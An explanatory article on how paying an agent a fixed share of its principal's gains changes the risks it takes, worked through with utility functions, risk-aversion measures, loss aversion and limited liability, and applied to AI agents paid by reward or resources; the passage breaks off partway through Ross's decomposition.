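# Paying an agent a share of its principal's gains: how it changes the risks the agent takes, and what follows for AI agents

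## What a share of the gains is, and how attitudes to risk are measured

Owners often leave risky decisions about their money to someone else, as shareholders do with managers, investors with fund managers, and landowners with tenant farmers. In economics, the principal is the party who delegates the decision and owns the resulting gains or losses. The agent is the party who makes the decision, and may be a person, a firm or an AI system. A common way to pay an agent is to give it a fixed fraction of whatever the decision earns. This ties the agent's income to the principal's results, but does not by itself determine how much risk the agent will take with the principal's money.

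Suppose an agent receives 0.05% of its principal's gain and must choose between two projects. One yields $1,000,000 or nothing, at even odds. The other yields $300,000 for certain. The gamble yields $500,000 on average, so a risk-neutral principal, who cares only about the average amount, wants the agent to take it. For the agent, the choice is between an even chance of $500 or nothing and a sure $150. A risk-neutral agent would also gamble, since $250 on average is more than $150, but other agents might not. The choice depends on how much the agent values the first $150 compared with the next $350, and for some agents it also depends on what else they own.

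### The parts of the arrangement

The gain x is the principal's return from the decision before subtracting the agent's payment, and it can be negative. A payment schedule f gives the agent's payment for each possible gain. Under the simplest schedule, the agent receives a constant share s of the gain, so f(x) = sx. In the example, s is 0.0005.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) calls this rule a linear contract. One of its examples is a brand that uses an AI agent to write its marketing. Brands now usually pay the provider by the token (a fragment of text) or by subscription, but they could instead pay according to profit or audience engagement. *On the (Mis)use of Wealth as a Proxy for Risk Aversion* (Bellemare and Brown, 2010) describes an older use of linear contracts, in farming. A tenant with a share of zero works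 for a fixed wage, a sharecropper keeps a fraction of the harvest, and a tenant with a share of one pays the landlord a fixed rent and bears the whole risk of a bad season.

Taken literally, a share covers losses too, so an agent with a 10% share owes $5,000 on a $50,000 loss. A contract with limited liability sets a minimum payment so that the agent does not bear its share of losses. Dütting and colleagues include limited liability in their model by ruling out negative payments, and they assume that both parties are risk-neutral. If both are risk-neutral, and leaving aside the agent's costs, an agent with any positive share of both gains and losses ranks gambles exactly as the principal does. Their rankings can differ if one of them is not risk-neutral.

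The agent's outside wealth is everything it has apart from its share, including savings, other income and any fixed fee in the same contract. The agent ends up with outside wealth plus f(x), and its attitude to risk concerns that total. Bellemare and Brown point out that most of the contract literature sets outside wealth to zero to concentrate on the contract. This simplification is harmless for some utility functions but badly misleading for others.

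### Expected utility and certainty equivalents

A utility function u assigns a number to each level of wealth. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The decision-maker prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The agent in the running example has the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), with w in dollars. The function comes from *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by the research organisation Forethought that proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Suppose the agent starts with no wealth and can choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The utility of $100 is about 0.632 and the utility of nothing is 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0.316. The utility of $40 is 0.330, so the agent takes the $40, although the gamble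 pays $50 on average.

If the sure offer falls to about $37.99, its utility is also 0.316, and the agent is indifferent between the offer and the gamble. That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a decision-maker values as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent, here $12.01. For a risk-neutral decision-maker, the certainty equivalent is $50 and the risk premium is zero.

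The utility numbers only rank gambles. An extra dollar adds less utility when the agent has $1,000 than when it has $10. As Forethought notes, this describes which gambles the agent prefers. It does not imply that the agent will work less hard for the dollar when it is rich.

### Absolute and relative risk aversion

The more sharply a utility function bends, the larger the premium. The second derivative u″ seems the obvious measure of the bend, but it has a defect. Multiply u by ten and every ranking of gambles stays the same, while u″ grows tenfold. Dividing by the slope u′ removes the problem. The result is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion:

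A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

The standard accounts are those of Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and of the economist Kenneth Arrow a year later, and economists know A as the Arrow–Pratt measure. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, gives a short derivation. Take a small gamble ε that averages zero, and ask what sum a the decision-maker would give up to be rid of it, so that E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − a). Approximate the left side by u(w) + ½u″(w)E[ε²] and the right side by u(w) − u′(w)a. Solving for a gives

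a ≈ ½ × A(w) × E[ε²]

The premium is therefore approximately half the absolute risk aversion, A, times the variance of the gamble. The agent in the running example has an A of 0.01 at every level of wealth. An even chance of $10 or nothing has a variance of 25, so the formula gives a premium of 12.5 cents, which is correct to within a hundredth of a cent. The $100 gamble has a variance of 2,500, so the formula gives $12.50, while the true premium is $12.01. The approximation gets worse as the gamble grows, and it is useless at the scale of the running example.

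Toda repeats the derivation for gambles that multiply wealth instead of adding to it. To avoid such a gamble, the decision-maker would give up a fraction of wealth equal to half the variance of the proportional gamble times R(w) = w × A(w), the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A measures aversion to gambles of a fixed dollar size, and R to gambles sized as a fraction of wealth.

Both coefficients describe behaviour at a single point on the curve, but they support conclusions about large gambles when the comparison holds at every point. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, shows that if one decision-maker's A is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, the first has an equal or lower certainty equivalent for every gamble, whatever its size. For risk-averse investors choosing between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher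 average return, the first also puts no more dollars into the risky asset than the second. The converses hold too. Crawford warns that the certainty-equivalent and investment tests can disagree if initial wealth is uncertain, which matters for agents with other income.

A change in the share differs slightly from both of these thought experiments, because it changes the size of the agent's gamble but not its outside wealth. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, study this kind of change. They define size-of-risk aversion as willingness to pay a greater percentage above the expected loss to insure against a larger risk. The agent in the running example has this aversion. It would pay about $5.12 to insure against an even chance of losing $10, which is 2.5% above the expected loss, and $62.01 to insure against an even chance of losing $100, which is 24% above.

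### How risk aversion varies with wealth

Economists mostly work with a few families of utility function, which differ in how A and R change as wealth rises. In the table, α, γ and b are positive constants.

| Family | Utility function | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) | 1 − e^(−αw) | α | αw |
| Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) | w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w if γ = 1 | γ/w | γ |
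| Increasing relative risk aversion, an example | log(w + b) | 1/(w + b) | w/(w + b) |
| Decreasing relative risk aversion, an example | log(w − b), for w above b | 1/(w − b) | w/(w − b) |

A CARA agent takes the same dollar gambles whether it is rich or poor. Because e^(−α(w + x)) equals e^(−αw) times e^(−αx), existing wealth only rescales the utility of every outcome by the same factor. The agent in the running example values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $37.99, whether it has no savings or a million dollars in the bank. Its caution depends heavily on α. Forethought considers an agent with α = 0.000001, which is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. That agent is close to risk-neutral for gambles of that size but very cautious when millions are at stake.

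A CRRA agent accepts the same gambles, as proportions of its wealth, however rich it is, so it accepts larger dollar risks as it gets richer. With log utility and $100 of outside wealth, the $100 gamble is worth $41.42. With $10,000 it is worth $49.88, almost its average payoff of $50. To give a sense of γ, Toda supposes an even chance that your lifetime income falls by 10% and asks how large a rise in the other case would make up for it. The answer is 12.5% with γ = 2 and about 20% with γ = 5. He guesses that most people's γ is between 2 and 5.

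An agent with increasing relative risk aversion puts a smaller fraction of its wealth at risk as it gets richer. For the utility function log(w + 100), R rises from 0.5 at $100 to 0.91 at $1,000. CARA agents also have increasing relative risk aversion, since their R is αw. An agent with decreasing relative risk aversion puts a larger fraction at risk as it gets richer. For example, log(w − 100) suits an agent that must keep $100 and gambles only with the rest. Its R is 2 when it has $200 and 1.11 when it has $1,000.

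Arrow hypothesized that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth while relative risk aversion rises, and Bellemare and Brown cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that support both claims. The function log(w + b) fits this pattern, but neither the CARA nor the CRRA family does. Bellemare and Brown show that even if absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, the best contract can give a richer agent either more or less of the risk, because wealth also changes how much an extra dollar of pay is worth to the agent.

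A more basic caveat is that people often do not act as expected-utility maximisers at all, as observed in *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, a series of reports on the risk attitudes of AI agents. Forethought says much the same of AI systems, which generally cannot compute an exact maximum. A utility function for a real agent is an approximation that observed choices can support or undermine.

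### Two readings of the principal's preferences

A principal who wants the agent to choose "as I would" could mean two things. Let U be the principal's utility function and W the principal's other wealth. On the whole-gain reading, the principal ranks gambles by the expected value of U(W + x), ignoring the agent's payment. On the after-payment reading, the principal ranks them by the expected value of U(W + x − f(x)), which is U(W + (1 − s)x) for a proportional share. Bellemare and Brown use the after-payment reading in their model.

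For a risk-neutral principal, like the one in the running example, the readings agree at any share below one, because the factor 1 − s shrinks every average in the same proportion. They also agree for a CRRA principal with no other wealth, who cares only about proportions. For other principals, how much the readings differ depends on the size of the share. Paying out a share s multiplies a CARA principal's absolute risk aversion towards the whole gain by 1 − s, so a share of 0.05% lowers it by 0.05%, which hardly anyone would notice, while a share of one half halves it.

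If the principal has a CARA function with α = 0.000001, an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing is worth about $379,900 to the principal on the whole-gain reading. On the after-payment reading, the sure gain that matches the gamble is only about $55 higher with a 0.05% share, but it is about $438,100 with a 50% share, since the agent carries half the risk. If the safe project yielded $400,000 instead of $300,000, a principal paying a 50% share would prefer the safe project on the whole-gain reading and the gamble on the after-payment reading. An instruction to match the principal's preferences would then be ambiguous unless it specified the reading. The after-payment reading is also circular, because the principal's ranking of gambles depends on the share the principal is trying to set.

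### What a share is for

A share of the gains divides risk between the principal and the agent. It also motivates effort, because an agent that keeps part of the gain has a reason to make it larger. According to Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, a fee schedule must both allocate risk satisfactorily and create suitable incentives to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change to it could make one party better off without hurting the other.

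A share can also influence which gamble the agent chooses. This is separate from motivating effort, since an agent that would work just as hard for a flat fee still has to pick a project. Influencing the choice can conflict with dividing the risk well. If the principal is risk-neutral and the agent is risk-averse, the best way to divide the risk is for the principal to bear all of it and pay the agent a fixed sum. But that agent is paid the same whether it picks the $300,000 project or the gamble, so its pay gives it no reason to prefer either. The subject here is the agent's choice among gambles, with effort held constant unless it affects that choice.

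### What "reward" means for an AI system

The word "reward" has at least two meanings when the agent is an AI system. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the reward is a number that scores the system's behaviour. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can set that number to 0.05% of the principal's gain without giving the system anything it can keep or spend.

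Reward can also mean resources, such as money or computing time, that the system controls afterwards. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer AI systems such resources in return for honest work, and notes that AI systems are not currently entitled to pursue their own goals. A system that does hold resources has a counterpart to outside wealth. Forethought defines an AI's wealth as its net worth plus the present value of its future payments.

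Forethought argues that the difference matters in practice. A developer could hand out points in a score it controls at almost no cost. But a system that is cautious about points might be close to risk-neutral about money if it also cares about something else that money buys. Measuring its risk aversion in points would not reveal that.

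## Predicting the agent's risk-taking from its utility curve and its share

To predict whether the agent in the running example will take the $1,000,000 gamble or the safe $300,000, the principal needs to know the agent's utility function, its share and usually its outside wealth.

### Induced utility

The projects pay in the principal's dollars, while the agent's utility function applies to the agent's own wealth, so one has to be translated into the other. Write w₀ for outside wealth. A gain of x leaves the agent with w₀ + sx, and its utility as a function of the principal's gain is

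v(x) = u(w₀ + sx)

This is the agent's induced utility. An agent with utility u and share s ranks the principal's gambles exactly as someone with utility v would if they owned the whole gain. Everything known about risk aversion therefore applies to v. By the chain rule, v′(x) = s × u′(w₀ + sx) and v″(x) = s² × u″(w₀ + sx). Dividing one by the other gives the agent's absolute risk aversion towards the principal's dollars:

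Aᵥ(x) = s × A(w₀ + sx)

The share appears twice in this formula. Outside the brackets, it is the amount the agent gains or loses for each dollar the principal gains or loses, so a smaller share makes the agent less cautious. Inside the brackets, it affects the agent's wealth after a gain. A smaller share leaves the agent poorer at that point, which adds to its caution if it is more cautious when poorer. The utility function determines which effect is larger.

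The agent's certainty equivalent in the principal's dollars is the sure gain to the principal that the agent values as much as the gamble. It equals the agent's own certainty equivalent divided by its share, s. If an agent with a 0.05% share values an even chance of $500 as much as a sure $100, it values an even chance of a $1,000,000 gain to the principal as much as a sure gain to the principal of $200,000.

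### Comparing the agent with the principal

Let the principal have other wealth W and absolute risk aversion A_P. On the whole-gain reading, which ignores the cost of paying the agent, the principal's aversion at a gain of x is A_P(W + x). The comparison theorem that Pratt published in 1964 then gives a test. Suppose that

s × A(w₀ + sx) ≤ A_P(W + x)

at every gain the gambles can produce. Then the agent accepts every gamble that the principal would accept in place of a sure amount. If the inequality is strict over some range, the agent also accepts some gambles that the principal would refuse. If the inequality is reversed throughout, the agent refuses some gambles that the principal wants. If it holds at some gains and fails at others, the agent can be too bold with one project and too timid with another.

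Crawford gives a short proof. Let uₐ be the utility function with the higher absolute risk aversion everywhere, and u_b the other. Then uₐ is a concave transformation of u_b, meaning that uₐ = ρ(u_b) for some increasing function ρ that flattens as it rises. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

E[uₐ(x)] = E[ρ(u_b(x))] ≤ ρ(E[u_b(x)])

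The left side is the utility uₐ of the first decision-maker's certainty equivalent, and the right side is uₐ of the second's. So the first certainty equivalent is no higher than the second, for a gamble of any size.

For a risk-neutral principal, the right side of the test is zero. Any risk-averse agent with a positive share is therefore too cautious, and the remaining question is by how much.

The theorem covers only choices between a gamble and a sure amount. When the agent chooses between two risky projects, raising its share can change its choice more than once. Suppose project A yields $1,000,000 or $3,000,000 at even odds, while project B yields $2,000,000 with 95% probability and nothing otherwise. Project A has the higher average, $2,000,000 against $1,900,000. The agent with u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) chooses A with a 0.001% share, B with a 0.01% share and A again with a 0.05% share.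 With the smallest share, it is nearly risk-neutral and takes the higher average. With the middle share, it chooses B to avoid A's wide spread. With the largest, it is so cautious that it chooses A to avoid B's 5% chance of getting nothing. A principal who observed only the smallest and largest shares would see the agent choose A both times and might wrongly conclude that the share did not matter.

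### Constant absolute risk aversion

For a CARA agent, A is the same number α at every level of wealth, so Aᵥ = sα. The agent's aversion to risk in the principal's dollars is therefore proportional to its share and doesn't depend on its outside wealth. If the principal has the same utility function, an agent with any share below one accepts every gamble the principal accepts, and some the principal rejects.

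That holds on the whole-gain reading. On the after-payment reading, the principal's coefficient is (1 − s)α, so the agent is less risk-averse than the principal if its share is below one half, and more risk-averse if it is above.

The agent in the running example has an α of 0.01, so a 0.05% share gives it a coefficient of 0.000005 towards the principal's dollars. Its certainty equivalent for the $1,000,000 gamble is

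−(1/0.000005) × ln(½ + ½e^(−5)) ≈ $137,300

It therefore takes the safe $300,000, though the risk-neutral principal would prefer the gamble. With a 0.0005% share, which pays at most $5, the same agent values the gamble at about $493,800 and takes it. Above a share of about 0.018%, which pays at most $180, the agent chooses the safe option. If a principal doubted the agent's commitment and raised its share from 0.01% to 0.05%, the agent would switch from the gamble to the safe $300,000.

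If the agent owned the whole gain, it would value an even chance of a million dollars at only $69. A principal with this utility function would also accept $69 in place of the gamble, and would be alarmed by an agent that turned down $300,000 to take it.

### No outside wealth

A CRRA agent with nothing but its share behaves quite differently. Its induced utility is

v(x) = (sx)^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) = s^(1−γ) × u(x)

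The share s multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same positive number, which leaves the agent's ranking of gambles unchanged. With log utility, it instead adds the constant log s, which also leaves the ranking unchanged. If the principal has the same utility function and no other wealth, the agent makes the same choices the principal would, whatever the share.

Take γ = ½, which amounts to a square-root utility function. With a 0.05% share, the average of √0 and √500 is 11.18, the utility of $125, and dividing by the share gives $250,000. With a 50% share, the agent could earn up to $500,000, and the answer is still $250,000. This agent prefers the safe $300,000 whatever its share, so the principal cannot make it bolder by paying it less or more cautious by paying it more. (If γ is one or more, a chance of ending up with nothing is intolerable to the agent, which is a problem of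 ruin.)

Other utility functions fall on either side of this case. Multiply Aᵥ by x to get the agent's relative risk aversion towards the principal's gain. With no outside wealth, this is

Rᵥ(x) = sx × A(sx) = R(sx)

An agent with share s approaches a gain of x with the relative risk aversion, R, that it has at a wealth of sx. A smaller share lowers sx, so the agent takes more risk if R rises with wealth and less if R falls with wealth. This is Crawford's result on relative risk aversion, with the share in place of initial wealth. He compares investors who apply the same proportional gamble to different amounts of wealth. Changing the share of an agent with no outside wealth also applies the same proportional gamble to a different amount of wealth.

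The utility function u(w) = log(w + 100), for example, has increasing relative risk aversion. An agent with this function and no outside wealth values the $1,000,000 gamble at about $289,900 when its share is 0.05% and about $493,900 when its share is 0.0005%.

The agent with u(w) = log(w − 100), which must keep its first $100, illustrates the decreasing case. The running example would sometimes leave this agent with nothing, so here the project instead yields $500,000 or $1,500,000 at even odds, an average of $1,000,000. The agent values this project at about $848,300 with a 0.1% share, $824,500 with a 0.05% share and $731,700 with a 0.025% share. At 0.025%, the bad outcome pays $125, only $25 more than the agent needs, so the agent treats the project as more dangerous even though it has less money at stake. An AI agent that had to pay for its own computing time out of its share could be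 in this position.

Economists disagree about which pattern is more common. Arrow hypothesized that relative risk aversion rises with wealth, which implies that agents with no outside wealth take more risk when their share is smaller. Graves (1979) argues in *Relative risk aversion* that it falls with wealth, based on Milton Friedman's findings about how much money people hold as they get richer. Money holdings are very indirect evidence of how an agent chooses projects, and neither view can replace observations of the agent itself.

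### Outside wealth

Most agents own something besides their share, even if it is only a fixed fee in the same contract. For a CRRA agent with outside wealth, the absolute risk aversion towards the principal's dollars is

Aᵥ(x) = sγ/(w₀ + sx) = γ/(w₀/s + x)

The form on the right means that an agent with outside wealth w₀ and share s behaves exactly like someone with the same γ who owns the whole gain and has other wealth of w₀/s. With a 0.05% share, $100 of outside wealth has the effect of $200,000, and $10,000 has the effect of $20 million. As w₀/s grows, the agent's aversion to any given gamble falls towards zero.

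An agent with log utility, a 0.05% share and $100 of outside wealth values the $1,000,000 gamble at about $289,900, slightly less than the safe $300,000, so it takes the safe option. With $10,000 of outside wealth, it values the gamble at about $493,900 and takes it. The agent prefers the gamble when its outside wealth is above $112.50, so adding a fixed fee of $20 to the contract would change the poorer agent's choice without changing its share.

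Suppose the principal has the same γ as the agent and other wealth W. On the whole-gain reading, the agent is bolder than the principal if w₀/s is greater than W, and more cautious if it is smaller. For example, suppose both have log utility, the agent's share is 0.05%, and the principal has another $1,000,000, which makes the gamble worth about $414,200 to the principal. If the safe project yielded $400,000, the principal would want the gamble, but the agent with $100 would play safe because its effective wealth is only $200,000. If the safe project yielded $450,000, the principal would want the safe project, but the agent with $10,000 would gamble.

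For CRRA agents, only the ratio of outside wealth to the share matters, so multiplying outside wealth by 100 has the same effect as dividing the share by 100. The log columns of the next table show this. Each entry is the sure gain to the principal that the agent values as much as an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing.

| Share | Largest payment | CARA, α = 0.01, any outside wealth | Square root, no outside wealth | Log, $100 outside | Log, $10,000 outside |
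|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $69 | $250,000 | $9,900 | $90,500 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $6,900 | $250,000 | $90,500 | $414,200 |
| 0.05% | $500 | $137,300 | $250,000 | $289,900 | $493,900 |
| 0.0005% | $5 | $493,800 | $250,000 | $493,900 | $499,900 |

Extra outside wealth makes an agent more willing to take a given gamble only if its absolute risk aversion falls with wealth. If that aversion rises, the agent becomes more cautious. Princeton's lecture notes *Portfolio Allocation with One Riskless, One Risky Asset* (2009) derive the same pattern for the amount an investor puts into a risky asset, and treat falling aversion as the normal case. According to Zeckhauser and Keeler, Pratt observed that many people would feel they ought to pay less to insure against a given risk the richer they were.

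Zeckhauser and Keeler provide what is needed for a general rule about the share. Let z = sx be the agent's payment, and consider the quantity z × A(w₀ + z). If it rises as z rises, then scaling up the agent's payments makes the agent more averse to them in proportion, and a smaller share makes it bolder towards the principal's gambles. They show that

z × A(w₀ + z) = R(w₀ + z) − w₀ × A(w₀ + z)

If relative risk aversion is constant or rising and absolute risk aversion is falling, the right side must rise with z. An agent that fits Arrow's two hypotheses therefore takes more risk with a smaller share, whatever its outside wealth. Where the payment is negative, falling absolute risk aversion is enough, because a larger share of a loss both raises the stakes and leaves the agent poorer. CARA agents also take more risk with a smaller share, as do CRRA agents with some outside wealth.

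Economists now call this quantity partial relative risk aversion. *On relative and partial risk attitudes* (Chiu, Eeckhoudt and Rey, 2012) extends it to more general changes in risk and applies the results to precautionary saving, portfolio choice and firms facing uncertain prices.

The rule can fail when relative risk aversion falls with wealth. Zeckhauser and Keeler give the example u(w) = −e^(1/w), with w in units of $100,000. For an agent who starts with $10,000, z × A(w₀ + z) rises until the payment z reaches $15,000, then falls. Suppose a project will gain the principal either $400,000 or $1,200,000, at even odds. With a 5% share, the agent finds the project as good as a certain gain to the principal of about $520,000. With a 10% share, that figure rises to about $540,000. The larger share makes the agent bolder here because all the possible payments are above $15,000.

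Outside wealth can also remove such a reversal. The agent with u(w) = log(w − 100) became more cautious as its share shrank because the $100 it needs had to come out of that share. If it has $300 in the bank, its utility from a payment z is log(200 + z), the same as that of a log agent with $200 of outside wealth, so a smaller share makes it bolder. Whether the agent relies on its share to meet its basic needs can matter more than the exact shape of its utility curve.

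The next table collects the cases.

| Agent | Outside wealth | Absolute risk aversion towards the principal's dollars | Effect of a smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Any | 0 | None |
| CARA | Any | sα | More risk-taking |
| CRRA | None | γ/x | None |
| CRRA | Positive | γ/(w₀/s + x) | More risk-taking |
| Increasing relative risk aversion | None | R(sx)/x | More risk-taking |
| Decreasing relative risk aversion | None | R(sx)/x | Less risk-taking |
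| Falling absolute and rising relative risk aversion | Any | s × A(w₀ + sx) | More risk-taking |
| Decreasing relative risk aversion | Positive | s × A(w₀ + sx) | Depends on outside wealth and the range of payments |

### Very small shares

Several columns of the earlier table approach $500,000, the average payoff, as the share shrinks. The approximate formula for the risk premium explains why. The agent's payment is sx, and its variance is s² times the variance of the gain. In the agent's own dollars, the premium is therefore about ½ × A(w₀) × s² × Var(x). Dividing by s converts it into the principal's dollars:

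premium ≈ ½ × s × A(w₀) × Var(x)

This goes to zero as the share does, so an agent with a smooth utility function becomes nearly risk-neutral towards the principal's gamble. The Princeton notes use the same reasoning to show that a risk-averse investor puts some money into any risky asset with a higher average return than the safe one. A stake of size ε adds an expected gain proportional to ε but a variance proportional to ε², so the gain outweighs the added risk when the stake is small enough.

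The $1,000,000 gamble has a standard deviation of $500,000 and a variance of 2.5 × 10¹¹. For the CARA agent with a 0.0005% share, the formula gives a premium of $6,250, and the exact figure is $6,249. If the agent's share is 0.05% instead, the formula gives $625,000, which must be wrong because it exceeds the gamble's average payoff. The formula is accurate only when the agent's payments are small compared with 1/A, which is $100 for this agent.

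The agent's risk-taking depends on the size of its payment, so the percentage alone is a poor guide. If the project yields $1 billion or nothing, a 0.0005% share pays up to $5,000, and the CARA agent values the gamble at about $13.9 million, although its average payoff is $500 million. A principal who tested this agent on million-dollar projects and found it almost risk-neutral would greatly underestimate its caution on a billion-dollar one.

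The limit also requires A(w₀) to be finite. For a CRRA agent with no outside wealth, A is γ/w, which grows without bound as wealth approaches zero. As the agent's share shrinks, its payments get smaller, but its aversion to each dollar of risk grows just as fast, so the square-root column has the same value at every share. A single dollar of outside wealth would make the limit hold, although the share would have to be very small before the agent came close to risk neutrality.

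### Rabin's calibration theorem

A theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000 shows that near-neutrality over small payments is not just a quirk of a few convenient formulas. Suppose that, whatever its wealth, an agent would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. It must then value the last $100 of its wealth at least as much as the next $110. Because the utility curve flattens as wealth rises, its slope at the top of this $210 range can be at most 10/11 of its slope at the bottom.

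The same argument applies to each further $210. After a hundred steps, or $21,000, an extra dollar adds less than a ten-thousandth of the utility it added at the start. Because gains beyond that point add almost no utility, Rabin calculated that this agent would have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum of money, however large.

The theorem also implies that if an agent maximises the expected utility of its total wealth, and its attitude to large gambles is at all reasonable, it cannot be noticeably averse to small ones at every level of wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility and $10,000, for example, accepts an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $101.02. Such an agent is cautious mostly when a large part of its wealth is at stake, and a small share of the principal's gain never puts that much at stake.

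The CARA agent in the running example has the extreme preferences that Rabin thought absurd. It would refuse a gamble with an even chance of losing $70 or gaining any amount, however large. Forethought concedes that an AI with this utility function might seem a little silly, but argues that an AI's attitude to risk need not look sensible to humans. If so, experience with human agents is a poor guide to how small a payment has to be. With a 0.05% share, an agent with α = 0.000001 would value the $1,000,000 gamble at about $63 less than its average payoff, while the agent with α = 0.01 and the same share would value it at over $360,000 less.

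People are often cautious even over small amounts. Holt and Laury concluded that their experiments gave "clear evidence for risk aversion, even with low stakes" (quoted in Bellemare and Brown). By Rabin's argument, a smooth utility function of total wealth cannot easily explain that result without implying absurd choices over large stakes. Dropping expected utility does not necessarily solve the problem. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to quite general alternatives.

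One possible explanation is that people judge a payment on its own, without adding it to what they already have. Bellemare and Brown note that leaving wealth out of the utility function makes roughly this assumption. An agent with square-root utility that ignores its savings values the $1,000,000 gamble at $250,000 at any share, even if it has a million dollars in the bank. Predictions of an agent's risk-taking should therefore use the wealth it takes into account, which may be much less than the wealth it owns.

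### Loss aversion

People also tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. Rabin suspected that this was the main reason people turn down small gambles. Loss aversion puts a kink in the agent's utility at the point that separates gains from losses, and the small-share limit does not hold when there is such a kink. The same exception applies to the investor in the Princeton notes, who may stay out of a favourable gamble altogether if the utility function has a kink at current wealth.

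Suppose the agent counts any pay above zero as a gain and any pay below zero as a loss, and ignores the rest of its wealth. A standard value function for such an agent uses the same power β for both sides and multiplies losses by a factor λ greater than one:

V(y) = y^β for y ≥ 0, and V(y) = −λ(−y)^β for y < 0

The agent's pay is y = sx. Substituting this into either line of V factors out s^β, so V(sx) = s^β × V(x). The share therefore never changes which of two gambles the agent prefers, as with a CRRA agent that has no outside wealth.

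Suppose β = 1, λ = 2, and a project gains $1,000,000 or loses $600,000 at even odds. It earns $200,000 on average, so a risk-neutral principal wants it. With a 0.05% share, the agent gains $500 or loses $300. It refuses because it counts the loss as 600, which is more than the 500 it could gain. With a 0.0005% share, it gains $5 or loses $3, counts the loss as 6 and refuses again. The CARA agent with a 0.0005% share values the project at about $184,000 and accepts it, although its utility function is extreme by human standards.

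Near a smooth point on the utility curve, the agent's risk premium shrinks with the square of its share, while its average payment shrinks only in proportion to the share. Near a kink, both shrink in proportion, so a loss-averse agent requires the same average gain for the principal per dollar of risk, however small the agent's share. If an agent has a kink at zero pay but also cares about total wealth, a small share removes most of the caution due to the curvature but leaves the caution due to the kink.

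This kind of loss aversion has less effect if the project cannot lose money. In the running example, the worst outcome pays the agent nothing, which is not a loss by this standard, so λ has no effect. With β = 0.9, the agent values the $1,000,000 gamble at about $463,000 whatever its share, and chooses it over the safe $300,000.

An agent might instead treat the $150 from the safe project as money it already has. The gamble then offers an even chance of gaining $350 or losing $150, and with β = 1 the agent refuses it if λ is above about 2.33. Here too, the agent makes the same choice at every share, because the $150 scales with the share too. If the agent instead measures gains and losses from a fixed number of dollars, such as last year's pay, the share can change its choice, because a small enough share turns every possible payment into a loss.

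## Checking the range of outcomes: losses, floors, caps and ruin

The project in the running example cannot lose money, so a share of its gains is also a share of its whole outcome. Many projects can lose money, and most agents owe their principal nothing when that happens. A contract that pays "10% of profits" is proportional only when there is a profit. The results for proportional shares hold only where pay moves in proportion to the gain, so a principal has to check whether the agent's projects could produce outcomes outside that range.

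### Floors

Suppose a project gains $1,000,000 with 40% probability and loses $1,000,000 with 60% probability. It loses $200,000 on average, so a risk-neutral principal would rather do nothing. A risk-neutral agent with 1% of the gains and no share of the losses gets $10,000 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent expects to gain $4,000, so it takes the project. If it also bore 1% of the losses, it would expect to lose $2,000 and would decline.

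A smaller share doesn't solve the problem. With a 0.1% share, the agent still expects $400 from the project, so it prefers the project to nothing. Risk aversion doesn't solve it either, because the payment is never negative, and any agent that prefers more money to less will accept a chance of gaining some with no risk of losing any. A tiny share also makes the agent almost risk-neutral about its own payments, which leave out the principal's losses. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 and a 0.0005% share therefore values this project as much as a sure gain to the principal of about $394,000. It would turn down a sure $390,000 for the principal in favour of a project that loses the principal $200,000 on average.

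Without the floor, the same agent can be far too cautious. With a 0.05% share of gains and losses, a $1,000,000 loss costs it $500. It would refuse any project with more than a 0.67% chance of that loss, however much the project might otherwise gain. With the floor, it would accept a 99% chance of the loss for a 1% chance of a gain of any size.

An agent's losses can have a floor even if its contract doesn't set one, because the agent can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the contract makes the agent bear 1% of losses, but the agent owns only $5,000. In the bad case it would owe $10,000 and could pay only half. Its expected pay from the 40/60 project is $4,000 minus $3,000, or $1,000, so a risk-neutral agent goes ahead. It would decline only if it had more than $6,667 to lose. Most AI agents own nothing, so their floor is zero whatever their contracts say, unless the principal can take away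 something else they value.

Some contracts raise the floor by paying only on gains above a hurdle. Suppose the agent in the running example receives 0.05% of the principal's gains above $400,000. The safe $300,000 project now pays the agent nothing, while the gamble pays it $300 or nothing. The CARA agent, which chose the safe project under a plain 0.05% share, now gambles. It would even choose a 10% chance of $1,000,000, worth only $100,000 on average, over the safe $300,000.

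### Ross's decomposition

For smooth schedules of any shape, the economist Stephen Ross worked out how pay changes an agent's attitude to risk in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004). To keep the notation short, count any outside wealth as part of f, so that v(x) = u(f(x)). The derivation runs as it did for a proportional share, except that v″ gains an extra term, f″ × u′(f), because the slope of the schedule can now change. The result is

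Aᵥ(x) = f′(x) × A(f(x)) − f″(x)/f′(x)

Ross compares the agent with someone who has the same utility function but owns the whole gain, and whose risk aversion is therefore A(x). The difference between them has three parts:

Aᵥ(x) − A(x) = −f″(x)/f′(x) + [A(f(x)) − A(x)] + [f′(x) − 1] × A(f(x))

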